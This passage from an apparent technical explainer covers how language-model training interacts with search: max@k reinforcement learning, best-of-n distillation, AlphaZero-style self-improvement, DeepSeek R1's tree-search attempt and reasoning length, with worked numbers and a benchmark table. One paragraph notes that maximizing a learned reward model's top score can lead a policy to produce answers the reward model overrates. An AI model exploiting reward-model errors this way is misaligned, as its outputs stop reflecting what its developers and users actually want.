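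Suppose a model can write a program in a safe way that always passes 60% of the tests, or in a bold way that passes all of them 30% of the time and none otherwise. For a single answer, the safe way scores twice as high on average. With best-of-8, where the model makes eight attempts and the best is picked, the bold way passes every test 94% of the time, while the safe way still passes only 60% of the tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning would teach the model the safe way, removing the bold attempts that best-of-8 needs.

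The remedy is to train the model to maximize the expected best score among k answers, or max@k, because the search will return the best of k answers. To compute an answer's reward, the software averages the best scores from every group of k sampled answers that contains it, rather than using the answer's own score.

In the dinner example, the four replies (curt, curt, stiff and warm) scored 0.5, 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0. With k = 2, each reply belongs to three pairs. The best scores in the stiff reply's pairs are 1.0, 1.0 and 2.0, so its new reward is their average, 1.33. Each curt reply gets 1.17 and the warm one gets 2.0. The stiff reply's lead over the curt ones shrinks from 0.5 to about 0.17, because a search will rarely return a stiff or curt reply when a warm one is available.

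Earlier methods of this kind assumed that every answer came from the current policy. PPO and GRPO often reuse a batch for several updates, so some answers come from a slightly older version of the policy. Bagirov and colleagues derived a correction for these answers. They trained with eight answers per problem and measured the share of tests that the best of 128 programs passed.

| Test set | Original, one program | Trained, one program | Original, best of 128 | Trained, best of 128 |
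|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 31.7% | 37.0% | 71.0% | 71.8% |
| LiveCodeBench | 26.6% | 33.8% | 59.8% | 61.6% |
| LiveBench | 15.8% | 18.4% | 24.1% | 27.8% |
| CodeForces | 6.1% | 8.0% | 22.6% | 25.5% |
| MBPP | 7.0% | 14.6% | 61.9% | 71.0% |

Both figures rose on all five sets, though the gain on CodeContests with 128 programs was tiny. Training with any of four alternative methods with the same aim lowered the best-of-128 result on both CodeContests and LiveCodeBench.

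The rewards here came from running tests, so the program with the highest score did best on those tests. With a reward model trained on human ratings, the highest of k scores is the most likely to contain a large error. Training a policy to raise that highest score could lead the policy to occasionally produce an answer that the reward model scores far too highly.

### Training on the results of a search

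Another way to combine the two uses, called best-of-n distillation, is to search during training and teach the model to give the selected answers directly. Its simplest form, rejection sampling, fine-tunes the model on the highest-scoring of n answers to each training prompt. If the assistant learned perfectly from the best of four, it would give the warm dinner reply 76% of the time from a single sample.

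Distillation can also use reinforcement learning. When answers rarely repeat, best-of-n multiplies the probability of an answer by n × F^(n−1), where F is the share of the reference model's answers that score no higher. The ideal policy multiplies it by e^(reward/β), apart from rescaling. The two agree if β is 1 and the reward is

(n − 1) × ln F.

With n = 4, an answer that beats half the others gets a reward of 3 × ln 0.5, or −2.08, and one that beats nearly all of them gets a reward close to zero. Best-of-n is therefore the ideal policy for a reward that depends only on an answer's rank, and a developer can train a model towards it as towards any other policy. Bagirov and colleagues list several versions of distillation, including one that estimates F and others that learn from pairs of the best and worst samples.

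Distilling best-of-16 on 100,000 prompts would take about 3.5 million units in the earlier example: 32 for each search and 3 to train on the winner. Best-of-16 would add roughly the same amount of compute when serving 113,000 user prompts. The distilled model will be less reliable on prompts unlike those it trained on, because the reward model no longer scores its answers. It also learns the reward model's mistakes.

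Training and search can improve each other. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, used a network to guide a Monte Carlo tree search at each move. It then trained the network to predict which moves the search had favoured and who won. The improved network guided a better search, which produced better training examples. The rules gave every game an exact result, and each position had a limited number of legal moves.

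DeepSeek tried something similar with language while developing R1, its reasoning model, and reported in January 2025 that it had not worked. The team divided answers into steps, searched over them with the help of a value model, and used the solutions it found to train both the policy and the value model. Text offers far more possible continuations than a chess position, so the team limited how many the search could explore at each point, but then the search tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. The search also relied on the value model at every step, and the team found it hard to train one that was accurate enough. DeepSeek still thought that tree search could improve answers when paired with a good value model, but the team could not get the policy to keep improving round after round from its own searches.

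Others have had more success in mathematics. In their August 2026 survey, Wei and colleagues cite several systems that learn repeatedly from their own tree searches, including rStar-Math, which uses small models. They also report that tree searches are hard to run in parallel, which slows each round of training, and that learned scorers for single steps still perform much worse than exact checks. DeepSeek's trouble with its value model therefore seems common.

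### Search inside the answer

R1 learned a different kind of search. DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning, mainly with rewards for correct final answers, and did not set how much it should write before answering. Models trained this way learn to try an approach, check it and go back if it fails. Given 17 × 24, such a model might write that 17 × 25 is 425 and mistakenly subtract 24 to get 401. It might then write that 7 × 4 ends in 8, so the answer must too, and subtract 17 instead to get 408.

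This has features of both fine-tuning and planning. The model explores alternatives while its parameters stay fixed, as in planning, but it learned how to explore through fine-tuning, and no reward model has to run while it answers. It can drop a bad idea partway through, which best-of-n can't do, and it doesn't need a separate value model to decide when. But the search happens one token after another, so extra hardware doesn't shorten the wait the way it does for parallel samples.

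The length of reasoning models' answers also weakens the main efficiency argument for fine-tuning. If a reasoning model writes 4,000 tokens where the earlier model wrote 200, each answer takes at least 20 units of computation instead of 1. Best-of-16 with the earlier model takes 32, so the reasoning model saves at most 12 units per prompt. It must therefore answer at least 500,000 prompts, instead of 194,000, to save as much computation as its training used. Training a reasoning model also takes more computation, because the answers sampled in training are just as long.

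Much of that writing can be unnecessary. Wei and colleagues note that strong models often overthink simple questions. A dinner reply, for example, does not need 4,000 tokens of reasoning. They cite a method that trains several models together to reason in short drafts, which kept much of the accuracy while using a fraction of the tokens.
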